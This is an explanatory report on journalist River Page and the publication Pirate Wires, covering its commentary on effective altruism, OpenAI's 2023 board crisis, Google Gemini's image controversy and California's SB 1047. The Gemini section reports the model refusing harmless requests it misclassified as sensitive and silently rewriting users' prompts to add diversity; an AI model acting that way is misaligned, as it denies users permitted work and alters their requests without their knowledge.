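# River Page and Pirate Wires on AI politics, effective altruism and AI safety

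## River Page's career and his writing on technology

River Page is an American journalist who writes about politics, the internet and culture. He was a staff writer at Pirate Wires, a publication and podcast on technology, politics and culture that the venture capital executive Mike Solana founded in 2020. By December 2024 he was a reporter at The Free Press, the news site that Bari Weiss started. Pirate Wires took a side in the American debate over AI, and covered the 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board, the 2024 controversy over images from Google's Gemini model, and the business interests of Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation backed a California bill on AI safety. Solana is much better known than Page, and readers can easily attribute his former employer's opinions to Page.

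### From Substack to The Free Press

Page's early work consisted of political and cultural essays. Compact, a magazine that mixes social conservatism with left-leaning economics, published his "Fake Gay History" in April 2022 and "How Democrats Became the Anti-Charisma Party" that July. He lived in the Florida Panhandle at the time, according to Compact's author page, *River Page*. He also wrote "The CIA and the New Dialect of Power" for American Affairs, a policy quarterly. The essay opens with the "digital facelift" that the Central Intelligence Agency announced in January 2021, according to American Affairs' author page, *River Page*. The agency wanted to attract younger applicants who might distrust its mission and to diversify its workforce. Page has also written for the Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, according to his biography on The Free Press, *River Page*.

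He also wrote a Substack newsletter, "Chain Smoking to Babylon", subtitled "An extended tour of the American mind". The directory entry Reletter's *Chain Smoking to Babylon* lists 36 issues. The newsletter's subjects ranged from Canada's euthanasia law to Oprah Winfrey and female cult leaders. In its most recent post, Page thanked readers for about a year of support and said he no longer wanted to charge them because he would be concentrating on other writing. That post followed one looking back on 2022, and he had a byline at Pirate Wires by 23 April 2023, so he probably changed jobs in early 2023. Reletter's *Pirate Wires* lists him as one of four writers, with Solana, the managing editor Brandon Gorrell and Sanjana Friedman, who covered San Francisco.

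### Pirate Wires and its founder

Solana has run Pirate Wires while working at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. In *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, a profile for the libertarian magazine Reason, Suderman (2022) described him as a vice president who handled the firm's branding and tried to attract young investors and companies to it. Suderman also called him an outspoken critic of moralising, pessimistic journalism about technology. Founders Fund's page *Peter Thiel* now lists Solana as chief marketing officer.

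Pirate Wires began as a single newsletter in the summer of 2020. In his statement for the launch of its website, Solana recalled watching San Francisco "crumble" during the pandemic and reading writers who he thought considered the disorder necessary. He hired staff as the audience grew, then moved the publication off Substack, in which he is an investor. In *About Us*, Solana describes four newsletters. The Industry covers the technology business. The White Pill, named after internet slang for a reason to be hopeful, covers science and invention. Dolores Park covers San Francisco politics, and the flagship carries features, guest posts and Solana's own letter.

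Pirate Wires charges $20 a month or $120 a year and has more than 100,000 subscribers. Solana defends the paywall by arguing that writers who depend on advertising need clicks, and because social media algorithms decide who gets them, the writing "inevitably flattens to a single voice". Readers who pay directly, he argues, free the writer from that pressure. His account of advertising is plausible, but his case for subscriptions is weaker, because paying subscribers have tastes too, and a publication that built its audience on irritation with progressives has a commercial reason to keep supplying it.

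Pirate Wires has also had advertisers. Episode notes on moon.fm's *Pirate Wires* show a partnership with Polymarket, an online prediction market, from September 2024, and podcast segments on its election odds. That December, Pirate Wires reported that employees of Kalshi, a rival market, had secretly paid social media personalities to accuse Polymarket's chief executive of crimes, and disclosed in the same report that Polymarket was an advertiser.

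Solana also works for Founders Fund, which helped to fund the newsletter in its early days, as did Thiel. Solana maintains that Pirate Wires is fully independent. On 4 September 2024 its podcast carried a 90-minute interview with Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and military software. Founders Fund is a long-standing investor in Anduril, and the episode notes on moon.fm list the company's latest fundraising of $1.5 billion among the topics. None of this shows that anyone at the firm told Solana or his staff what to write, and given his opinions, he would presumably have wanted to interview Luckey anyway. But his employer benefits when technology companies do well, and readers of his arguments against regulating them should know that.

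Politico called Pirate Wires libertarian-leaning, The Guardian called it a conservative newsletter, and UnHerd called it "MAGA-adjacent". Solana's own politics are also hard to classify. The Atlantic's profile of him, the opening of which RealClearBooks ran as *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), begins by listing his views. He thought the court cases against Donald Trump were "fake show trials", but also that Trump was "the greatest clown in human history". He compared the attack on the Capitol to other riots of the previous year and said that the rioters should have been shot, an opinion he later withdrew.

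The podcast wavered in the same way. The notes for *Pirate Wires* on 7 June 2024 read "vibe shift in tech seems to favor Trump". Later that month, in *Trump Coin Chaos, Fake Right Wing Vibe Shift In Tech?, Ukraine Update*, Solana and his guests discussed the same shift under the heading "The Evidence Is Weak". Pirate Wires is consistently enthusiastic about building things and dislikes progressive politics, but its attachment to the Republican Party is looser.

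### The vocabulary of the dispute

Some of the terms in the argument over AI already favour one side of it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. They compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do. Some multiply even a small chance of human extinction by the number of present and future lives that would be lost, and conclude that reducing that chance does more good than almost any other use of money. This reasoning led a movement with roots in charity for the global poor to become a major funder of work on AI risk.

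*AI safety* means research and policy intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Those who work on it include engineers who test models for dangerous abilities and people who lobby for laws. Many of them have no connection to effective altruism, though critics often treat AI safety advocates and effective altruists as one group.

An *AI doomer* is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. The term is mostly pejorative, and it lumps together people who put the danger at perhaps one in ten and want mandatory testing with people who think disaster is nearly certain and want development to stop. An argument that refutes the second position may not refute the first.

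*Accelerationism*, in this context, is the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Accelerationists point out that delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug, and they doubt that officials can write sensible rules for machines nobody has built yet. They disagree with the safety camp mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a law passed now would make it less likely.

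The *tech right* consists of technology founders, investors and writers who oppose progressive politics and most regulation of their industry. A person can oppose one without opposing the other.

### How Page reports

Page's report on r/meth, a Reddit forum for people who use methamphetamine, is the clearest example of his method. Page (2023) published it at Pirate Wires on 23 April. Solana wrote the introduction, which put the community at 144,000 people and called the piece a "surreal weekend read". Users traded practical advice and discussed "shadow people", the figures that many of them see after days without sleep. One moderator, himself an addict, tried to warn others away from the drug.

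Page treats the forum as a place with its own customs and government. In a passage that survives in RealClearBooks' *The Strange and Fascinating World of r/meth* (2023), he compares the moderators' stability to that of an Italian government. His source is a "bright and empathetic drug addict" who used a pet photographer's name as a pseudonym on Reddit and then emailed a reporter he had never met from an ordinary account. The detail is funny and makes the man vivid, but it also gives other members of the forum a fair clue to who had been talking to the press, which is a drawback when the subject is an illegal drug.

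Page writes that self-pity has driven online life since the 2010s but "is hard to find" on the Reddit forum r/meth. He may well be right about the forum's tone, which most readers wouldn't expect, but this is weaker evidence about addiction. People who post cheerfully about a drug are self-selected, and those who have quit in misery or died no longer post. The forum's membership figure of 144,000 also counts accounts rather than drug users.

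Page later turned to politics. On 19 February 2025 The Free Press published his article "The Online Right Is Building a Monster", about right-wing trolls who make antisemitic and misogynist memes and other bait to enrage liberals. Two weeks later the essayist Meghan Daum interviewed him about it on her podcast, The Unspeakable, in the episode *Is the Online Right Eating Itself?* (2025). Daum had assumed that most of the trolls were bots or teenagers, but Page told her that many are grown men. Removing fake accounts would do little to stop these men, and they can't be expected to grow out of it as teenagers might.

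The conversation then turned to young men's preoccupation with their bodies. Daum raised Instagram and TikTok as possible causes. According to her summary, Page gave an economic explanation, saying that a man who believes he will never afford a house or a middle-class family life may feel that his body is the one thing he can still control.

This is a hypothesis with several weaknesses. Rich men lift weights too. Housing costs and the use of image-heavy apps also rose over much of the same period, so we can't use the timing to tell his explanation from the one Daum offered first. A better test would compare young men who use the same apps but face very different housing costs. The hypothesis is still informative about Page, because he looked for a material, offline cause of strange online behaviour when many commentators would have blamed the platforms or the men's characters.

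### Does "tech right" describe him?

River Page is a former Pirate Wires writer who has also written for Compact and the Washington Examiner, so he can look at first like a member of the tech right. Some of his writing supports that impression. He mocked the Democrats for lacking charisma, and his American Affairs essay started from an intelligence agency's language of diversity. On Substack he wrote of Canada's "so-called" medical assistance in dying, after Parliament had opened it to people who were not terminally ill. That remark is poor evidence of a party line, because the law's critics include disability activists on the left as well as religious conservatives.

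Other passages point firmly the other way. After the November 2022 shooting at a gay bar in Colorado Springs, Page wrote on Substack that the killer was a "right-wing Christian terrorist". In the post's opening, which Reletter preserves, he says the murders were inspired by Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis and by Libs of TikTok, a social media account that exposes liberal and gay people to conservative ridicule. He also names the panic over the supposed "grooming" of children. To support this, Page would need evidence that the killer followed these figures or repeated their claims, because shared hostility to gay people would not be enough. Still, the sentence makes Page's own politics clear, and few writers on the tech right would have published it.

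He wrote that before he joined Pirate Wires, and he wrote his attack on right-wing trolls after he left. Neither reads like the work of a right-wing partisan. These writings give no evidence about the other half of the definition, opposition to regulating the technology industry. "Tech right" suits Solana reasonably well, but Page comes across as a cultural critic of liberal institutions who worries about inequality and has little patience with the online right, and the label misses most of that.

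### AI in the publication's other coverage

Outside the policy disputes, the podcast treated AI largely as popular culture. On 17 May 2024, days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could speak in a convincingly human voice, Solana, Gorrell, Friedman and the entrepreneur John Coogan spent about 24 minutes discussing the prospect of AI girlfriends. The heading in the *Pirate Wires* notes was "We're All Getting Girlfriends!"

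A week later Solana, Gorrell and Friedman returned to the same product. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, was threatening legal action over "Sky", one of the model's voices, which she thought copied her own. The hosts asked whether it sounded like her. Resemblance matters in such a dispute but does not settle it. In a well-known case over a singer's voice in a car advertisement, an American appeals court also gave weight to the advertiser's intent to imitate her.

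The podcast discussed AI-made images on 13 September 2024, in an episode that covered the rumour that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. City officials had found no credible reports to support the rumour. The notes on moon.fm describe an "AI meme war" that came after the first Facebook posts and before Trump repeated the story in a presidential debate. The images kept a false story in circulation as a joke, so they mattered even if they deceived no one. Five days later the podcast released Solana's interview with Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which covered AI among other topics.

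Pirate Wires has covered the industry more directly. A list of its posts, which omits the writers' names, includes an account of a data-centre founder's "listening tour" of rural Colorado. Another post explains an interpretability project by Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network.

Page was a writer, not one of the podcast's regular hosts, and he speaks in none of the twenty episodes from late April to mid-October 2024 whose show notes list the participants. His colleagues conducted every discussion of AI in those episodes. Apart from material on effective altruism, SB 1047 and political bias in models, the freely available record contains no article or recorded remark by Page on chatbots, AI companions, deepfakes or AI's effect on jobs. Solana's enthusiasm for the technology is not evidence of Page's views. Page may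 have written about these topics for subscribers, since Pirate Wires keeps its archive behind a paywall.

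## Effective altruism, AI risk and biased models in Pirate Wires

Sam Bankman-Fried gave critics of effective altruism their best evidence. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after he secretly moved billions of dollars of customers' money to his own trading firm. He was also the movement's most famous donor. He had gone into finance to give his earnings away, and FTX's charitable fund paid for work on AI risk. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

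Critics inferred that the philosophy had helped to cause the crime. Someone who judges actions only by their expected results can talk himself into stealing if the good he hopes to do is large enough. Bankman-Fried had made this inference easy in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, who offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would keep playing. He said he would, with a caveat. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so someone who cares only about that number never stops. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives is roughly one in 840.

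Effective altruists can reply that most of them reject both fraud and bets of that kind, and that one donor's crimes are weak evidence about thousands of others. This reply defends the philosophy better than it defends the movement's leaders, some of whom had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried from his former colleagues years earlier. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) described two essays published after the sentencing as "mighty takedowns" of the movement. One was by the philosopher Leif Wenar, who proposed in Wired to put Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial too. But Schliesser also called Richard Pettigrew's reply to Wenar "rather sensible".

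### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the verdict, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors had explained very little, so people in the industry speculated about their reasons. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want AI development to slow down. Roberts (2023) quoted the remark in Fortune three days after the dismissal and thought it "a safe bet" that the affair would make effective altruism even less popular.

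Solana was less cautious than Armstrong, who had at least written "if". In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, published that Thanksgiving, Solana wrote that "a handful of decel cult members" had taken over the non-profit that controlled OpenAI and tried to cripple the company. He never mentions Bankman-Fried. His argument is about group psychology and starts from OpenAI's unusual structure, in which the directors held no shares and so lost nothing if the company failed. He reasons that people with no money at stake compete for status instead, and that these directors wanted status among effective altruists, whose fear of AI had become "a kind of obsessive faith for atheists".

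The ties he lists were mostly real. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Tasha McCauley sat on the British board of the Effective Ventures Foundation, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI. An OpenAI spokesman told a reporter that none of the directors were effective altruists, but The Daily Beast called that claim "quickly debunked".

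The board's vote count is a problem for Solana's account, though. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so Toner and McCauley needed the votes of both remaining directors. One was Adam D'Angelo, the founder of Quora, whom Solana calls "arguably sane" and suspects of a commercial conflict because he owned a competing product. The other was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Solana can only ask whether the others had persuaded him. The link to Anthropic through Moskovitz is also weaker than it looks, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI itself $30 million in 2017.

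Solana also suggests that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear that AI will kill everyone, influenced the board. Part of his evidence is that Yudkowsky denied it without being asked. This is weak evidence, because someone who had no influence might also deny having it.

### The directors' reasons

The board said it fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications", a statement Rob Wiblin reads out in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, then said the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Solana quotes Lightcap and jokes that Altman lost his job for being "a bad texter", but does not address the word "safety". Lightcap's account, if correct, contradicts Solana's main explanation.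 Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, also denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement on safety. Shear had asked about the reasons before he took the job, and Solana himself calls him a committed AI doomer.

Toner gave details of the complaint in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures, and that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Solana had described the same quarrel as a chief executive's reasonable objection to a disloyal director.

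Sutskever is the more useful witness, because he had no formal position in the movement and had publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He also admitted that much of his material came from one colleague, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it with others involved. His testimony is therefore better evidence of what the directors believed than of whether they were right.

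Others have looked into that second question. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that Altman had misled directors about what their colleagues had said, and that his conduct merited dismissal. He rejected the claim that the board had fired Altman over AI safety or effective altruism. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated Altman for The New Yorker, and StationLM's podcast summary *Anthropic's Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026) describes their findings as "patterns of deception". But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board in early 2024 blamed a breakdown in trust and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

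Effective altruism still mattered somewhat. Solana cites a New York Times report that Toner told an OpenAI executive that destroying the company would fulfil her mission as a director. The Times's wording was milder. It reported her saying that this *could be consistent* with the mission, which was to benefit humanity and not to preserve a firm. Sutskever remembered her putting it more bluntly. A director who thinks AI might end human life will also mind more than most when a chief executive misinforms her about safety procedures, so the two women's beliefs probably affected how seriously they took Altman's behaviour. But that behaviour was the directors' stated reason for firing him, and two of them have since described it in detail. Solana treated it as "a total invention, a gross exaggeration", or a miscommunication.

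He also seems to have misread Altman. In the essay he explains Altman's support for regulation as an attempt to appease the effective altruists. Three months later, after Toner and McCauley had left the board, the Pirate Wires newsletter reported that Altman was again calling for an international body to oversee AI, and added, "UGGGGGhhhhhhh please stop." Altman no longer had those two directors to placate, though he may still have wanted to please safety-minded staff or governments.

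### Doomers and accelerationists

Solana also criticized his own accelerationist side at the end of the OpenAI essay. He complained that the technology industry had spent a week cheering for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and his staff and might have ended up in control of the technology. He asked what Microsoft's control would mean for censorship or competition, and wrote, "Our own cult, perhaps?" He still thought a giant corporation would "probably" be a better owner than a "well-meaning" group of Rationalists, but he could not see why anyone was pleased about it.

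This worry is compatible with part of the safety movement's case. Solana dismisses the idea that an AI might escape human control, but he takes seriously the danger that one company close to the government might control it. People who fear the first danger often fear the second too. They disagree with him about the remedy, since a licensing regime or an international regulator could strengthen the large incumbents he distrusts.

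The podcast gave doomers some airtime. On 8 September 2023 Solana debated AI for about 22 minutes with Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who has raised money for effective charities and worries about reckless competition between AI companies. Seven weeks later the hosts discussed venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's accelerationist "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The headings "Media Melts Down" and "Tech Writers Hate Tech" suggest they treated it mainly as a story about the press. In April 2024 they argued about the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget that had received harsh reviews, and asked whether it was acceptable to "rip founders trying to build". That question is about manners, since accelerationists have no obvious reason to protect a bad product from its reviewers.

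Page took part in all of those episodes. ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of river page* lists him in 19 Pirate Wires episodes between 18 November 2023 and 19 April 2024, so he was a regular on the show until shortly before he left the publication. By 25 July 2024, Bari Weiss's podcast was introducing him as a Free Press writer. None of the 19 episodes has a heading about effective altruism or OpenAI's board. The show notes don't attribute any opinion on doomers or accelerationists to him, and the insults in the OpenAI essay are Solana's alone.

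Pirate Wires used the term "doomerism" loosely. In February 2024 its newsletter announced that Mark Zuckerberg was "here to dispel AI doomerism", but Zuckerberg had said that recent layoffs had less to do with AI than with companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. Someone can worry about losing jobs to AI without expecting it to cause human extinction, and evidence about layoffs has no bearing on whether extinction is likely.

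### Gemini's historical images

The same newsletter led with a different scandal, over the image generator Google had added to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, a female pope and non-white American founders. The tool also rejected some requests for images of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from producing any images of people.

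Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of Google Search, published the company's explanation the next day. He wrote that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog will probably want to see a range. But the engineers had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than they intended, and it refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive.

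Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, reported the machinery behind this in more detail, from people close to the project:

1. A user asks for a picture, and Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model whose only job is to rewrite it.
2. The smaller model expands the request. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes a set of requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench, a Native American in a hard hat and so on.
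3. The rewritten text goes to a diffusion model, the kind of system that makes pictures by gradually removing noise from a random image. This stage includes a check for forbidden content, such as self-harm or real people.
4. The system draws the pictures, checks them again and shows them to the user.

Google had trained the rewriting model on artificial examples that another language model produced using a "preamble" of several pages about diversity. The training method, LoRA, adjusts only a small set of numbers added to the model, so teaching it a narrow behavior takes little computing power.

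This account fits Raghavan's well. If the rewriter had learned to vary the race of every unspecified person, it would vary the race of a German soldier of 1943 just as it would a mechanic's, and the image model would draw what the new text described. Black Nazis could appear without anyone asking for them if the engineers had left out a rule for when the rewriter should leave a prompt unchanged.

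Solana overstates his evidence in places. He suggested to one source that Google had "three entire models all kind of designed for adding diversity", and the source agreed. But one of the three is the chatbot itself, and another only supplied training examples. The same source said that "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this", but the source worked close to the safety architecture, and half of that team's time is much less than half of Gemini's.

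Page was on the podcast both times it covered the story. On 23 February, the hosts spent about 26 minutes on Gemini, under a heading that included the question "Why Does It Hate White People?", and on 8 March they spent 18 minutes on Solana's report. The notes on ivy.fm do not attribute that question, or any answer to it, to Page.

### Ideology or bad tuning?

Stewart Baker (2024), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wrote in *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley* that Gemini's images "were not errors" but entirely deliberate. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Stratechery quotes, argued more carefully that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He pointed out that people ask for pictures of Vikings all the time, so Google could easily have predicted the result and should have caught it.

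Silver's point is hard to answer, but it is better evidence of negligence than of a wish to falsify history. Google plainly meant to vary the race of the people in its pictures, and it had an ordinary reason to do so. Image generators trained on the internet tend to draw doctors as white men, and OpenAI had announced a similar adjustment to its image model in July 2022. Google is much less likely to have wanted pictures of Black Wehrmacht soldiers, which embarrassed the company. The refusals are the best evidence of political bias. If the tool turned down requests for white families while drawing Black ones, general caution would not explain the difference, but a one-sided list of sensitive topics would.

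Solana also claims that colleagues warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch, and that the team knew the system was spoiling even harmless results. If his sources are right, Raghavan's account of the fault as an oversight is incomplete, because the team knew about it and nobody stopped it.

Solana jokes that Google "erased white people from human history", but he thinks "woke lunacy" is "only a symptom". In his telling, Google's search monopoly made so much money that the company never needed to compete, its teams stopped talking to each other, and no one was in charge. Human resources was one of the few departments that reached everybody, so its politics spread. He describes staff who were told to avoid phrases such as "sanity check", and managers who met resistance when they wanted to promote white men. Almost everyone he interviewed used the phrase "culture of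 fear".

These people were self-selected. Solana had asked readers who worked at Google to write to him in the previous month's newsletter, and those with a grievance were the most likely to reply. He concedes that most Google employees seem happy. Kiferbaum (2024), a former employee, offers some support in *How Google Blew Up Its Open Culture and Compromised Its Product*, where he wrote that the company had shut down its tradition of openness and that its products had suffered. But he left in 2023, before the launch. Solana's gloomier forecast, of "further clownery and failure", held up poorly, since Google's Gemini models were among the strongest available by the end of 2025.

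He also unfairly accused Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, of being unable to say what had gone wrong. Raghavan had already published the specifics, although Pichai's own memo to staff was vague. In the part that The Patriot Post's *Google Insiders Spill It on the AI Fiasco* reproduces, Pichai writes that Google has "always sought to give users helpful, accurate, and unbiased information".

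### From Gemini to the White House

Google let paying users generate people again in August 2024, with a new image model, but the political consequences lasted longer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". As one of its justifications, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which is clearly a reference to Gemini. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, though a developer that wants government contracts may find it easier to build one model for everybody.

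Under the order, developers must not "intentionally" encode partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The test of intent is hard to apply to a case like Gemini. Google meant the model to produce diverse images but said it had not intended images of Nazis as people of color, so an official would have to decide which intention counts under the rule. The disclosure test is more workable, because a user who could have read the rewritten request would have understood at once why the mechanic had changed race.

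The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as the threat to accurate AI and lists concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but no comparable ideas from the right. The New Republic published Virginia Heffernan's response that August under the headline "AI Doesn't Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It." People who objected to Gemini because its maker quietly edited users' requests to suit the company's politics also have reason to be uneasy when a government uses its purchasing power to set the politics of the answers.

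### Pirate Wires in 2026

In 2026, issue 159 of Pirate Wires' flagship letter covered attempts on Sam Altman's life. The publication described them as "a new cultural norm" and added that "every one of us is now at risk". The index of posts gives no author, though Solana wrote earlier numbered letters, including the one on OpenAI's board. A couple of attacks on one man can't establish a norm. That would require a count of attacks on executives and public figures over several years, or evidence that more people now approve of such attacks.

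According to the summary, the culture at large is to blame, not AI doomers. In 2023 Solana had nicknamed Yudkowsky "Bomb the Data Centers" because of an article saying that governments should be willing to enforce a treaty against advanced AI with air strikes. Yudkowsky was writing about action by states, not private individuals, and only evidence about the attackers' motives could connect them to his ideas.

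The other posts on AI in the same index are mostly positive. One follows Charlie Curran, a filmmaker who entertains millions with AI-generated films "while hollywood panics". Another reports on a gathering in Texas where Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others hoped to save American farming with AI "(and capitalism)".

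## The SB 1047 conflict-of-interest story

In the summer of 2024, Pirate Wires turned from the beliefs of effective altruists to their financial interests when it covered SB 1047. The bill, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, dealt with the safety of the largest AI models. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, promoting it and often helping to draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Encode Justice, a youth organisation; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate power and for a guaranteed income; and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Pirate Wires concentrated on Hendrycks.

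### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also applied to anyone who retrained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. When Friedman described the proposal in *California’s Controversial AI Bill* on 17 July 2024, no existing model was that large. She put Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest so far, at about half the threshold, and wrote that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, it doubles every five or six months, so the bill would soon have covered a handful of rich companies but few start-ups.

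Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

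The audit clause changed several times. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed amendments that included mandatory outside audits. Starting in 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. By mid-July Friedman was describing a simpler requirement to hire an outside auditor starting in 2028. The legislature then changed the start date from 2028 to 2026 and dropped the Division, leaving another state agency to write rules on auditors' independence.

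Other changes made the bill milder. The June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final version required "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law. Many of the last amendments came from Anthropic, as thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047*.

Friedman's article, which Pirate Wires called a "cheat sheet", is hostile to the bill but quotes it at length. Her best objection came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who asked how researchers could swear under penalty of perjury that a model was safe when experts disagree about what harm it could do. The final text required a signed statement and no longer mentioned perjury. She also made an important mistake when she wrote that a model acting without a user's request could count as a safety incident whether or not the behaviour was harmful. The bill counted only incidents that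 demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such errors were common. In late September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed several provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including those on perjury and shutdown.

River Page did not write the cheat sheet or the article on Hendrycks that followed it, and he has no known article or recorded remark about the bill. By then he was leaving for The Free Press or had already left.

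### Gorrell's case against Hendrycks

Brandon Gorrell, the managing editor, wrote the article about Hendrycks, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024). The main Pirate Wires site dates it Friday 19 July, which fits Gorrell's remark that Hendrycks's company, Gray Swan, had launched "on Tuesday". A sign-up page dates it 19 June, but that must be wrong, because the article mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave to a legislative committee on 2 July.

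Gorrell argued that Hendrycks had helped create a law that would make AI companies buy safety services while he co-owned a firm that might sell them. Some parts of this argument are much better documented than others.

The story begins with about $10 million in grants to CAIS from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation. The grants tie CAIS to effective altruism, but they give nobody a financial interest in the bill, since a foundation earns nothing when companies hire auditors.

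Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at CAIS's lobbying arm, said on a podcast in May that CAIS had created the arm partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries. After publication, he gave Pirate Wires a fuller account, which the editors added in a note. He said that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the lobbying arm, and Wiener then asked it to co-sponsor his bill. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so having a separate arm for it is ordinary. The sequence also counts slightly against Gorrell's suspicion, because Wiener approached CAIS first.

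Gorrell's statement that the fund wrote the bill "in all but name" is speculation. Calvin had said on the same podcast that his side gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Gorrell wondered whether this was "an issue of semantics" and pointed to Hendrycks's detailed thread explaining the bill, but someone can understand a bill without having written it. Hendrycks did play "a big role" in the drafting, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Other people wrote parts of the bill, though. The compulsory audits, on which the whole charge depends, appear among the Assembly committee's amendments. A sponsor may have suggested them, but Gorrell offers no evidence that one did.

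Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan is not in dispute, but it is much less certain whether SB 1047 would have brought the company customers. Its first products were Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a model built to resist misuse. It also had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government.

Hendrycks had answered that question on X two days before the article appeared. He said the bill's audits were the kind an accountancy firm does, checking that a company had done what it said it would. He added that Gray Swan had no "intention" or "plan" to offer them. Gorrell called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He noted that an intention is not a promise, and that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as a co-founder, though Hendrycks had described himself only as an adviser.

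The bill partly supports Hendrycks. It required developers to write their protocols clearly enough for an outsider to see whether they had followed them. But the auditor also had to assess whether developers had met their duty of reasonable care, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without judging the quality of the tests.

Gorrell argued more convincingly that Gray Swan could profit without auditing anyone. An accountancy firm auditing a model would need data about it, which the developer might use Shade to produce. The bill required developers to test their models and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, so demand for testing tools would probably have risen. Gorrell did not estimate how much of that business Gray Swan could have won. Few companies were going to pass the threshold, and those that did had their own safety researchers.

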